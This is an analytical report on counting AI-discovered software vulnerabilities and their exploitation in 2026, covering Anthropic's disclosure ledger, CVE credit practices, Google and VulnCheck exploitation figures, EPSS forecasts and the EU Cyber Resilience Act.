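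Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes what the company reveals about each flaw and when. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the ledger shows only a date and the hash of a document describing the flaw. Once Anthropic has sent the report, it adds the status, severity ratings and discovery date. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project, the type of flaw and normally the document itself. Anyone can then check the document's hash against the one in the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic had written that exact description by the time the hash appeared. The document includes steps for reproducing the flaw, so an outsider can test whether it is real.

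The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or published the hash. Only the date outsiders first saw the hash is independent evidence. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, which makes it harder to drop failures quietly. But the company decides which findings to enter, and more than 30,000 candidates have no entry.

### VulnCheck's audits of the ledger

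Anthropic opened its vulnerability disclosure ledger on 22 May. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found no additions after nearly three weeks. The ledger showed 27 fixed flaws, though Anthropic's announcement had referred to 88 published advisories. It gave CVE numbers for only 14, although all the published flaws had one, and it omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE Anthropic had named when it launched Glasswing. Ten findings were already past the 90-day deadline.

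According to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), more than 150 reports were overdue by late July, and the ledger still had its original 1,611 entries. Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings by then, and Garrity could trace 126 published CVEs to them. An analyst who assumed that flaws become public within 90 days would have been wrong about many of these findings. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were still overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days before it would publish them.

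A large update in late August brought the ledger to 2,736 entries but did not settle the argument. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger against 421 on the dashboard. The main ledger had 82 CVEs, while Anthropic's separate CVE list had 70. The ledger also had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt the confirmation rate.

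Two of Anthropic's publication rules explain some of these discrepancies. Anthropic withholds a flaw's identity until its disclosure window closes, so the ledger can lag behind the dashboard's total of patches. It also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to the description creates a new hash, so a withdrawn entry was not necessarily a false alarm. Neither rule explains why two of Anthropic's CVE lists disagreed.

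Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model does not have. That may well be true, but a count of serious flaws based on the model's ratings could still be about 1.8 times as high as one based on the maintainers'.

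Anthropic has since updated the ledger at least twice, on 2 October and 2 November, and CVE-2026-4747 is now in the CVE list. The November update lowered the total number of reports because Anthropic had found that many were duplicates of its own findings. A week later VulnCheck attributed 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, nearly twice the 230 on the dashboard, so the two counts evidently cover different sets. The bulk updates also make the ledger's reveal dates unreliable. Garrity found that these dates did not match the days the findings became visible.

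### Flaws that may never be published

Criminals, armed forces and intelligence agencies have reasons to keep flaws secret, and brokers buy and sell them. Outsiders cannot count these secret flaws, but the research organisation RAND once gained access to a private collection. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits that one group, under the pseudonym BUSBY, had gathered between 2002 and 2016. They defined a "zero-day" as any flaw with no public fix.

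The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after initial discovery. A quarter lasted about a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Over half of the collection was still unknown to the public when the data ended. Exploits bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often someone else found and disclosed the same flaw. The estimate depends on how often the holder checks its stock and discards flaws that have become public. The median share of flaws that someone else disclosed between checks was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. Treating all 14 years as one period gave 40%. On the 90-day figure, a vendor that took the full 90 days to prepare a fix ran little risk of someone else publishing the flaw first.

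These estimates come from a single group that chose flaws for their usefulness in attacks, so they may not hold for the ordinary bugs in the CVE List. They also leave out anyone who found the same flaw later and kept quiet, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher. Flaws can also disappear without a record. Some of BUSBY's stopped working in new versions because developers had rewritten the code for other reasons and never recognised a security problem.

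The estimates also predate capable AI models. Anthropic now says rediscovery is becoming more common, because if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, but it gives no rate. In the August ledger, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. That fits the claim, but it can't be compared with RAND's percentages, because Anthropic had revealed only some of its findings and some of the 18 may have been fixed by chance. If rediscovery has risen sharply, secret stockpiles should be losing their value faster than BUSBY's did.

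### China's disclosure rules

Under Chinese law, the state learns about some flaws before the public does. According to Mosk, regulations in force since 1 September 2021 give vendors two days to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about any flaw in their own products. The regulations also bar researchers from publishing details before a fix is available, and from sharing them with any overseas organisation except the vendor. A researcher in China can therefore report a Windows flaw to Microsoft, but not to a foreign coordinator that would pass it on.

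Chinese products are still well represented in the public record. Mosk counted 2,099 vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products published between October 2025 and September 2026, and 94% had a CVE and appeared in the NVD. The other 122 were only in China's national database, which publishes entries without CVEs in irregular batches. The rules seem to affect who publishes vulnerabilities more than whether Chinese products appear in the public record. VulDB, an independent issuer acting for researchers, issued 44% of the Chinese firms' CVEs, and Chinese firms disclose fewer vulnerabilities than American firms do.

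The 94% describes only flaws that someone published somewhere. It doesn't show how many the ministry knows about and the public does not, or what the ministry does with them. Mosk found no sign that the rules or their effects changed around April 2026, so the rules can't easily explain the jump in disclosures that year. Russia is harder to study because it keeps its own database, and Mosk found only ten Russian vendors with any CVE since January 2024.

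### Which way the gaps bias an estimate

While models are improving, a CVE count understates what they can find today because flaws are published after a delay. Limited human capacity adds to the understatement, since a model that finds ten times as many flaws produces few extra CVEs if the same people have to check and fix them. If discovery slows, the delay can make the count overstate current capability, because vendors would still be publishing flaws from the backlog, and the count could keep rising for months after the models had stopped improving. Counting candidates instead would overstate what models find, because candidates include false alarms and duplicates.

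Public data understate how many flaws attackers have because attackers keep some secret. The data also don't show whether that number is rising. If defenders rediscover more of these secret flaws, the disclosure count could even be misleading as a warning, because each one they find and fix adds to the count while reducing the attackers' stock.

China's rules have not changed since 2021, so they probably lower the level of the count more than its growth. That holds only if discovery inside China has grown at about the same pace as elsewhere. If Chinese researchers with new AI models were finding far more flaws than before, the ministry could see the increase well before it appeared in the CVE List.

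## Who is credited, and how AI discoveries are identified

The credits field in a CVE record can indicate whether AI found the flaw, but it is optional and has no standard way of marking AI. Credits can only show how defenders and independent researchers use AI, because attackers don't report what they find.

### The credit field

lmodel's *Slot*, a reference page for the CVE format, defines credits as statements acknowledging "specific people, organizations, or tools" for work on a vulnerability. That work can be research, discovery, remediation or coordination. Each credit is free text of up to 4,096 characters, and a record can hold several. The issuer may also give each credit a role. lmodel's *Enum* lists the roles, which include finder, reporter, analyst (someone who checks that the flaw is real) and coordinator. There is a role for tools too, but it suits an ordinary automated scanner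 as well as a language model. Because the role is optional, a bare name in the field may belong to the person who found the flaw or to someone who only passed on the report.

The CNA that publishes a record normally fills in its credits field. Authorised data publishers, which add information to other organisations' records, can also supply credits. The CVE Program's *CVE JSON record format* requires fields such as the affected product and a public reference, but leaves much of the rest optional. In August, the researcher Syed (2026) posted measurements of missing credits to a security mailing list. The Linux kernel developer Greg KH (2026) replied in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* that the problem was well known, because almost no field is required. Syed accepted that a CNA that leaves credits empty is following the rules.

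Credits also get lost after someone has supplied them. According to Syed, GitHub collects credits from reporters, asks them to accept, and shows the credits on the advisory's web page. Its advisories API also returns them, but its machine-readable vulnerability records leave them out. This gap is serious because GitHub's output of CVEs has grown fast. The NVD drops the credits from every CNA's records, so an analyst who uses only the NVD can't see who found a vulnerability.

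The CVE Program could add a marker for AI. Anyone can propose a change to the record format, a working group decides by consensus, and the CVE Board has the final say (CVE Program, *cve schema*). On 30 July 2026 the programme held an online forum on AI-enabled discovery, for which more than 700 people registered. Notes from the CVE Program (2026) record no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes. The follow-up actions were mostly surveys and summaries, and none concerned credit for AI. Two months later, Google's analysts noted that CVE records still had no standard tag for crediting AI (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

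### How much is missing

Mosk tried to identify who found each of the 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026. The official record listed a finder for fewer than half, so Mosk added acknowledgements from the advisories of 17 vendors, two disclosure programmes and three databases of open-source advisories. This raised the share with at least one known finder to 73.0%, leaving 47,630 CVEs with none.

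A single credit can name several parties, such as two researchers, one researcher's employer and the bounty programme they used. Mosk split each credit into its parts, removed intermediaries such as bounty platforms, and merged names that shared an online handle or a GitHub account. This produced a database of 41,299 credited finders. Of these, 39,597 were people, 1,649 were teams or organisations, 14 were AI systems and 10 were other automated tools. The remaining 29 entries were pseudonyms and one pooled entry for anonymous finders.

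The figure of 14 counts distinct names, not flaws, so an AI system credited with a thousand CVEs would count once. A researcher who found a thousand flaws with Claude and took the credit personally would count as a person. The low figure is therefore not evidence that AI finds few flaws.

The gaps are also largest where AI use is probably heaviest. Vendors' own security teams have the source code, and some have had the strongest models, but they often credit nobody. Mosk counts a flaw as an internal find only if a credited researcher works for the vendor or the vendor says it found the flaw itself. By that rule, 4.0% of vulnerabilities are internal finds. The true share must be higher, because Mosk records the finder as unknown when a vendor's advisory credits nobody for a flaw.

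Even an explicit internal credit may not show how a flaw was found. In Chrome's advisories, "reported by Google" could cover the work of an engineer reading code, a conventional testing tool or a language model. SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* found a handful of flaws with this credit in the advisories of late March and early April, then 16 on 15 April, 21 on 28 April and 100 on 5 May. SecurityWeek inferred that AI was the likely cause, which is reasonable given how quickly the number rose. Garrity suspected some mix of Mythos and Google's own models, but had no concrete confirmation of which tools Google had used.

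One way around the missing credits is to look at the type of flaw. Mosk treats memory-safety flaws, such as writing beyond the end of a buffer, as "AI-exposed". AI finds these most easily because they make a program crash or set off an automatic checker, so a model can easily test its own guesses. Memory-safety flaws made up 17.3% of CVEs published between January 2024 and September 2026. This measure doesn't need credits, but it can't identify individual AI discoveries. Before Glasswing, memory-safety flaws already accounted for 33.0% of the CVEs of firms that later joined, compared with 15.5% for other firms outside China. The difference came largely from the kind of software the firms make, since operating systems and browsers are mostly written in languages that don't manage memory automatically.

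### Counting Anthropic's discoveries

The count depends heavily on the rule used, even for one well-known company. In April 2026 VulnCheck searched the full CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and read every record that contained it. The table shows the counts that different rules give for those records. The counts for credits that mention Claude and for credits to Anthropic staff come from sorting the credit wordings VulnCheck published.

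| Rule | CVEs |
|---|---|
| The record contains the word "Anthropic" | 75 |
| The credit names Anthropic, its staff or its outside collaborators | 40 |
| The credit mentions Claude | 38 |
| The credit names Anthropic's own staff | 31 |
| A public statement ties the discovery to Glasswing | 1 |

The 35 records without a relevant credit describe flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' integrations with them. A careless search would have counted them as flaws that Anthropic's AI had found.

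Mozilla's Firefox accounts for 28 of the 40 credited CVEs, and each credits the same seven researchers "using Claude from Anthropic". Nine more credit Calif.io, an independent security firm that ran a "Month of AI-Discovered Bugs", in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic. VulnCheck's summary lists ten in this group, but its table credits one of them, in the encryption library wolfSSL, to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic alone. That credit doesn't mention Claude, and neither does the one for a flaw in OpenSSL, which names an Anthropic employee and two researchers from another firm. Claude may well have helped with both, but a search for its name would miss them.

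The only CVE tied to Glasswing is CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic described it as found and exploited by Mythos Preview without human help. The credit reads "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", and most readers would conclude from it that a person did the work with some assistance. It mentions neither Glasswing nor Mythos Preview; the connection to the programme comes from Anthropic's announcement. The name "Claude" also doesn't identify a model. Mozilla published 22 of the Firefox flaws on 24 February, six weeks before the Glasswing announcement, and the six it published in March have the same credit. This wording therefore doesn't help anyone compare discoveries before and after a new model.

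The November count of 442 CVEs is eleven times the April figure, but VulnCheck had widened its search to include GitHub advisories, Linux kernel code changes and Anthropic's ledger, with manual checks for flaws these sources missed. Some of the increase therefore comes from looking in more places. To measure growth, an analyst would have to apply the November search method to the records that existed in April.

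### How much AI makes an AI discovery

CVE-2026-34197, the ActiveMQ flaw that Naveen Sunkavally described as 80% Claude's work, shows how much AI can contribute to a discovery credited to a person. In a public write-up that Garrity quotes, Sunkavally describes always having Claude take a first pass at source code, with light prompting and a target machine for testing its ideas. Often Claude finds something interesting that isn't serious enough to report.

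The 80% figure is one person's impression, but most finders provide less information. If Sunkavally had reported the flaw without describing the method, outsiders would have had no reason to think AI was involved. A yes-or-no label wouldn't capture the case well either, because the ActiveMQ flaw would count if any AI assistance were enough but not if the AI had to have worked alone. The BeyondTrust flaw, CVE-2026-1731, would count even under the stricter rule, since Greig describes it as an autonomous discovery by Hacktron AI's agent.

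Several models may also work on the same flaw. Willison, a software developer and blogger, reproduces a disclosure timeline for a flaw in the programming language PHP. In the timeline, the security firm Wiz attributes the discovery, on 19 August 2026, to Wiz Atlas together with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone counting flaws by developer would have to credit this one to both Google and OpenAI or divide the credit, and anyone counting AI discoveries would have to avoid adding it twice.

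### The Berkeley list

The broadest count of AI-found flaws in 2026 draws on the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which began tracking AI-assisted discoveries after Glasswing's launch. Garrity combined the initiative's data with VulnCheck's list of Anthropic discoveries and counted 1,061 vulnerabilities by late July. Garrity's Anthropic count was only 126 at the time, so most of the total presumably came from Berkeley.

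The merged list covers "AI-assisted" discoveries, which is a loose standard. Garrity does not explain how Berkeley decides which flaws to include, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) describes Berkeley's contribution only as "telemetry". The criteria matter because a list built from public credits and write-ups would include Sunkavally's flaw and omit most of Chrome's, while a list based on suspicious jumps in a vendor's output might do the opposite. Garrity found that attackers exploited flaws on the merged list about as often as other flaws. If flaws get onto the list through public statements, that result applies only to discoveries whose finders disclosed using AI.

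Comparing the merged list with the growth in disclosures gives a rough idea of how many AI discoveries it misses. By Epoch AI's count, CNAs published 34,904 CVEs in the first half of 2026, 11,314 more than in the first half of 2025. Even if all 1,061 flaws on the list date from those six months, they make up 3% of the total and 9% of the increase. It seems much more likely that most AI discoveries have no label than that AI explains little of the growth, given what happened at Chrome and how few vendors say which tools they use. The labelled cases are not a random sample, so nobody can work out AI's true share from them.

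### Do AI-found flaws matter more?

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI is changing which types of vulnerabilities people find, as well as how fast they find them. Its analysts compared flaws that AI had probably discovered with all others, looking at Google's own risk ratings and at how many allow remote code execution. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network, and is among the most valuable things a flaw can allow. The figures below come from Markovic and from Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. The last row is 100% minus the low and medium shares.

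| | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Higher than medium risk | about 3% | about 3% |

By Google's ratings for January to August 2026, AI has been better at avoiding unimportant flaws than at finding the most dangerous ones. AI-found flaws are about twice as likely as other flaws to allow remote code execution, and far fewer are trivial, but the share above medium risk is about the same in both groups.

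The analysts used their own judgement to label flaws "probably found by AI" because they had no standard tag to rely on. Neither Markovic nor Mascellino says how many flaws were in the AI group or what evidence was required to include one. The gap in remote code execution could be partly due to chance if the group had a few dozen flaws, but not if it had several hundred. Even a large sample wouldn't make the two groups comparable.

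Google thinks selection explains much of the difference. Research programmes point their AI agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries between ordinary and privileged users, rather than scanning everything. The other group contains a lot of less important software. Mosk found that, before Glasswing, three issuers specialising in WordPress plugins and small web applications published a third of all CVEs outside the Glasswing and Chinese firms.

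A made-up example shows that the choice of which software to search could produce the whole gap. Suppose half of all flaws in infrastructure software allow remote code execution, compared with a fifth of flaws elsewhere, no matter who finds them. If AI agents search only infrastructure software, 50% of the flaws they find will allow remote code execution. If a fifth of the flaws everyone else finds are in infrastructure software, 26% of everyone else's finds will allow it. These percentages match Google's, even though AI in this example has no special ability to find serious flaws.

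Selection continues after the search. Sunkavally reports only the findings that seem worth a CVE, so Claude's weaker discoveries never enter the data. Developers also steer their models towards flaws that are easy to confirm. Mosk quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they concentrated on memory corruption for this reason, and memory corruption often leads to code execution. Finders are also more likely to write about AI's role in finding spectacular flaws than dull ones, which makes the spectacular ones easier for Google to label as AI discoveries.

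Unlabelled discoveries have a less predictable effect. Google acknowledges that public data undercount AI discoveries, partly because cloud providers often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE. AI discoveries that get a CVE but no label are counted in the comparison group. If these flaws are as serious as the labelled ones, they raise that group's 26% and hide part of a real difference. If they are mostly minor, Google's 50% describes only the discoveries people chose to publicise. A better test would compare AI and human discoveries in the same product over the same months, but that would require the credits that vendors leave out.

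Despite this selection, the finding is still relevant as a warning about attackers, because they also choose their targets and would rather have a flaw in a remote-access server than in an obscure plugin. If half of the flaws an AI agent finds in important software allow remote code execution, that is worth knowing whether the reason is the agent or the software. But the comparison can't support the stronger claim that AI inherently tends to find the flaws attackers want.

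### Reasons to claim AI credit, and to omit it

Firms that sell AI security tools have a commercial reason to credit them with discoveries. Wiz listed its own product first among the tools behind the PHP discovery. Every flaw in a programme called the Month of AI-Discovered Bugs will carry an AI label, however much a person contributed. Model developers benefit as well, and Garrity has wondered whether Glasswing was largely a marketing campaign. Garrity's employer also has a commercial interest, since it sells data on which flaws attackers use.

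Independent researchers have less to gain from crediting an AI model. Bug bounties pay for a valid report, so naming the model earns nothing extra, and it may hurt the report's reception. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum described growing distrust of AI-generated reports and of novices using AI, and some mentioned a need for separate queues for AI-submitted reports. Greg KH showed similar distrust in the mailing-list exchange about missing credits, where he decided that Syed was a bot and broke off with a sigh. A researcher who expects a slower or more sceptical reading has good reason not to mention Claude.

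Labelled discoveries therefore probably over-represent AI companies and their partners relative to individuals who use the same models without saying so. The bias may also change. AI credits were newsworthy in early 2026, but Sunkavally already uses Claude for every first pass through source code. As this kind of use becomes ordinary, fewer people will think it worth mentioning, and the number of AI credits could level off or fall even as AI does more of the discovery work.

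## How exploitation is recorded, and what the labels miss

Public evidence of what attackers do comes mainly from lists of exploited vulnerabilities. The publishers of these lists monitor different things and have reported very different trends for 2026.

### How a flaw gets onto a list

Researchers, vendors and partner organisations send evidence of exploitation to CISA, which has a web form for nominations. SC Media's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations* reports that the agency also buys threat-intelligence services that record malware seen in the wild and attacks on decoys. The article also reports that CISA adds flaws within 24 hours of receiving evidence, but the evidence may arrive long after the first attack.

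The directive behind CISA's catalogue concerns flaws that carry "significant risk to the federal enterprise", so attacks on software that federal agencies rarely use are presumably a lower priority. A listed flaw must also have a clear remedy, but if a product is too old to update, CISA accepts removing it from the network as the remedy. A flaw in an unsupported router can therefore still qualify.

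VulnCheck draws on public reports from many more sources. It added 495 CVEs to its catalogue in the first half of 2026, and Garrity counted 79 organisations and people who were first to report exploitation of at least one of them. Patchstack was first for 70 CVEs, the security firm CrowdSec for 64, the non-profit Shadowserver for 57, VulnCheck itself for 37, Wordfence for 20 and CISA for 19. The other 73 sources were first for the remaining 228, an average of about three each.

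The list therefore depends heavily on what a few organisations monitor. Patchstack and Wordfence protect WordPress sites, and a third of the 495 CVEs were in content management systems such as WordPress. If Patchstack had stopped publishing in January, the total could have been up to 14% lower even if attacks had not changed.

The number of exploited CVEs also depends on who issues identifiers. Garrity's data show a sharp rise in exploited CVEs from 2024, which Garrity links to WordPress security firms issuing identifiers in bulk. Attackers may have been exploiting flaws in WordPress plugins for years, but a list of exploited CVEs can't include a flaw that has no CVE. Issuing more identifiers has therefore raised exploitation counts as well as disclosure counts, although Zero Day Clock treats exploitation counts as unaffected.

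The choice of exploitation date also matters. Mosk uses the earliest of CISA's listing, VulnCheck's listing and the first public report. Using CISA's date alone can be badly misleading. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 639 days between a CVE's publication and its listing by CISA, and warns against treating the listing as the start of exploitation. Part of that delay arises because CISA started its catalogue only in 2021 and has listed many flaws from earlier years.

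### Which attacks the lists miss

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* had 1,380 entries at one point in 2025. It has grown since, but VulnCheck's catalogue clearly supplies most of the 5,718 exploited CVEs that Mosk found in the two combined.

VulnCheck's decoys test CISA's coverage more directly. The firm runs real, vulnerable machines on the internet and records attacks on them. In the first half of 2026, these machines recorded attacks using 61 of the 495 newly exploited CVEs. By the time of Garrity's report in July, CISA had listed 12 of the 61.

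Some of the other 49 may have been in products that federal agencies don't use, and CISA may have listed some of them later. But some of the missing attacks went beyond probing. Attackers used two flaws that CISA had not listed, both in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to break in, steal credentials, install cryptocurrency-mining software, and try to reach other machines.

VulnCheck's decoys also miss a lot, recording attacks that used only 12% of the CVEs the firm added in those six months. A decoy can only catch attacks on software it runs, and an attacker targeting a particular company has no reason to attack a decoy.

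In Mosk's data, coverage varies by software maker. The table includes CVEs published between January 2024 and March 2026, with exploitation recorded up to 28 October 2026.

| Maker of the software | Exploited CVEs | Share of the group's CVEs | Exploited CVEs listed by CISA | Median days from publication to first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 221 | 2.4% | 72% | 0 |
| 26 other large non-Chinese firms | 75 | 1.4% | 52% | 6 |
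| Chinese firms | 63 | 1.6% | 6% | 175 |
| All other firms | 1,265 | 1.5% | 16% | 17 |

Together, these figures imply that CISA listed only about a quarter of the exploited CVEs. Glasswing firms, which had early access to Mythos Preview, made the software in 14% of all the exploited CVEs but in about 39% of those that CISA listed. Tracking attacks through CISA's catalogue alone therefore gives these firms much more weight than using both catalogues would.

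The 175-day median for Chinese firms shows how slow detection can distort a comparison. Within 90 days of publication, the catalogues had evidence of exploitation for 0.6% of Chinese firms' CVEs, about half the rate for the other large firms. By October 2026, the Chinese firms' rate was slightly higher than that of the other large firms. An analyst who stopped counting after three months would have concluded that attackers were less interested in Chinese products.

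Mosk attributes the delay mainly to detection. The exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers take over in large numbers to build networks of infected devices. Few people check their home routers for intruders, while several Glasswing firms have teams that look for attacks on their own products. This explanation is plausible, but the dates can't rule out that attackers actually start using router flaws later.

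### Why the 2026 totals disagree

VulnCheck's count of 495 newly exploited CVEs was 10% higher than in the previous six months. Google Threat Intelligence Group's count was far smaller but grew much faster. Greig reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Rapid7's count was smaller still, at 40 confirmed cases, and had fallen slightly.

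VulnCheck's total is higher partly because it includes old flaws. Garrity's full report shows that for 148 of the 495 CVEs, the first evidence of exploitation appeared more than a year after publication, including 55 for which it appeared at least four years after. Greig describes Google's figure as the number of vulnerabilities both disclosed and exploited during the period, which would exclude these old flaws.

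Age explains only part of the difference. VulnCheck had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication for 191 of the CVEs it added in six months, still more than Google's total for eight months. Google counts only the cases it has tracked itself, while VulnCheck collects reports from dozens of organisations, including firms that monitor WordPress almost exclusively.

Google's separate count of zero-days rose from 78 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, whereas Mosk compares the date of exploitation with the date of the CVE record. A flaw first exploited after the patch but before the CVE record would therefore be a zero-day for Mosk but not for Google.

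The difference in growth is harder to explain. Google's period includes July and August, when there were many more disclosures than in the spring, and VulnCheck's does not. Google's analysts attribute the increase they found to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws after disclosure, not to "a flood of new zero-days". VulnCheck's data show no such acceleration up to June. Roughly 200 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

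VulnCheck's 2026 figure may still rise. If its data stop at the end of June, CVEs published that month had less than 31 days to qualify, and June had the most disclosures of the six months. Google's totals may also change, because it revises them when past incidents come to light. Google has had more time to add late discoveries to its 2025 figure than to its 2026 figure, so the real increase could be larger than the published one.

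Both totals count vulnerabilities, so neither shows how many attackers used each one. The BeyondTrust flaw that Hacktron AI's agent discovered counts as one exploited vulnerability in Google's data. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its disclosure, and another five within seven days. If the number of groups using each flaw rose from one to six, neither total would change, even though the rise would be an important sign of growing capability.

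### Why the exploited share fell

Garrity also divides the number of newly exploited CVEs by the number of CVEs published in the same period. This ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and had fallen to 1.4% by the first half of 2026. The drop alone doesn't show that attacks fell or that attackers are falling behind.

In the first half of 2026, however, exploited CVEs rose by 10%, from about 450 to 495, while published CVEs rose by 45%. The ratio of exploited to published CVEs therefore fell by about a quarter (1.10 / 1.45 ≈ 0.76). Exploited CVEs would have had to reach about 650 to keep the ratio level, so even a 40% rise, which would alarm most defenders, would have lowered it.

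Cisco Talos (2026), the security research group of the network company Cisco, found that listings of exploited flaws grew by 13% over the year to mid-2026. CVEs grew by 49% over the same period, so the ratio of listings to CVEs again fell by about a quarter.

The ratio also compares different sets of flaws, because the CVEs in the denominator are all new but many of the exploited ones are old. Cisco Talos found that 46% of the CVEs on its list of exploited flaws for 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. If organisations patch slowly and attackers keep using old flaws, the ratio will fall whenever disclosures surge, whatever attackers do with the new ones. Attackers may also exploit some of the new flaws months or years from now. A better measure would follow each group of CVEs for a fixed time after publication, as the 31-day count does. That count hardly changed, which suggests that attackers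 did not quickly exploit most of the additional flaws.

### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

Garrity found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities on the combined Berkeley and VulnCheck list of AI-assisted discoveries. The 14 include flaws in Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel, BeyondTrust and ActiveMQ. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks using four of them. Only one was among the 126 CVEs that Garrity had traced to Anthropic.

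Garrity compares the 1.3% with the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 1.4% includes exploited flaws from years ago, whereas CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) dates the AI-assisted discoveries to the first half of 2026.

A fairer comparison would use only the CVEs published in those six months, which Epoch AI counted at 34,904. Roughly 200 of these, or 0.6%, had evidence of exploitation within 31 days. Excluding the 148 CVEs that took more than a year to show evidence of exploitation leaves at most 347 that could have been published in the period, or 1.0%. The comparable rate for all new flaws was therefore probably between 0.6% and 1.0%, so 1.3% looks somewhat high.

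With only 14 cases, though, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the AI rate is about 0.8% to 2.2%, so these data are consistent with no difference or with a rate two or three times as high. The choice of software also matters, because attackers are more interested in Windows and remote-access servers than in most of what the CVE List contains, and AI developers tend to search important software first. Still, the result counts against the strongest fears, since a large share of AI-found flaws did not immediately lead to attacks.

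It is also an early result. CyberScoop notes that Glasswing began in April, and that Microsoft and OpenAI unveiled similar programmes in May. Many of the flaws on the list had been public for only a few weeks when Garrity counted the attacks.

The 1.3% rate measures how often attackers use flaws that defenders found with AI and then published. If a criminal group finds a flaw with its own model and exploits it, the flaw will eventually enter a KEV catalogue with no AI label, or with a credit to the researcher who noticed the attack. The rate could therefore stay at 1.3% even if attackers used AI far more.

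### EPSS is a forecast

EPSS scores are a tempting substitute for confirmed reports, which arrive late. FIRST publishes the scores, using a model that bases each 30-day forecast of exploitation on attack activity that security firms observe and on features of the flaw, such as the type of weakness and whether exploit code is public. A score can therefore respond to new activity before a catalogue does.

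Soon after publication, however, there is little attack activity, so the score rests mostly on the features. Mosk points out that early scores partly measure how dangerous a flaw looks. If researchers use AI to publish more exploit code, scores can rise even without any attacks. Mosk found that at Glasswing firms, the number of attacks EPSS predicted rose along with disclosures, but the number of exploited flaws did not.

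EPSS is still useful for deciding what to patch. Cisco Talos looked at about 3,700 CVEs with critical severity scores and found that 95% had an EPSS score below 5%. Only 32 scored 50% or more, and 25 of those were already in CISA's catalogue. The model uses observed attacks, so a flaw can score highly because attackers are already exploiting it. The overlap therefore doesn't show that EPSS predicted the attacks.

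A large group of low-scoring flaws can also be dangerous. If 3,500 flaws each had a 1% chance of being exploited within 30 days, the expected number exploited would be 35, which is more than if attackers exploited all 32 high-scoring flaws.

Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues tested how well EPSS predicts which flaws CISA will list. For each week, they mixed the flaws that CISA would list within 30 days with about 50 times as many that it would not, and ranked them all. In their test data, their own model placed 80% of the future listings in its top 20, more than three times the share for EPSS. The EPSS share must therefore have been below 27%.

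The test is somewhat unfair to EPSS because the researchers trained their model to predict CISA's decisions, whereas EPSS predicts exploitation anywhere. If EPSS correctly ranks a flaw in a WordPress plugin highly and CISA never lists it, the test counts that as a mistake. But another of their results suggests that EPSS gives less early warning of the flaws that need the fastest response. Flaws that CISA listed within 30 days of becoming eligible had lower EPSS scores just before listing than flaws it listed later.

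Changes to the EPSS model also make scores harder to compare over time. FIRST changed the model in June 2026, during the surge in disclosures. Mosk compared scores for the same vulnerabilities just before and after the change and found that the average moved little. A shift in the average that month is therefore unlikely to come from the new model alone, but a jump in a single vulnerability's score might.

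### The EU's reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in one. These reports could fill some of the gaps in the KEV catalogues, because the requirement covers router makers and small software firms as well as large vendors. It also applies before a fix exists, when CISA might still be waiting for one.

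According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. The duty doesn't cover exploitation that the manufacturer knew about before 11 September. Organisations that look after open-source software have similar duties where they are involved in developing such products.

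The EU's definition of exploitation seems narrower than CISA's. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. CISA explicitly includes failed attempts and attacks on decoys, so some flaws in its catalogue may never trigger a report in Europe.

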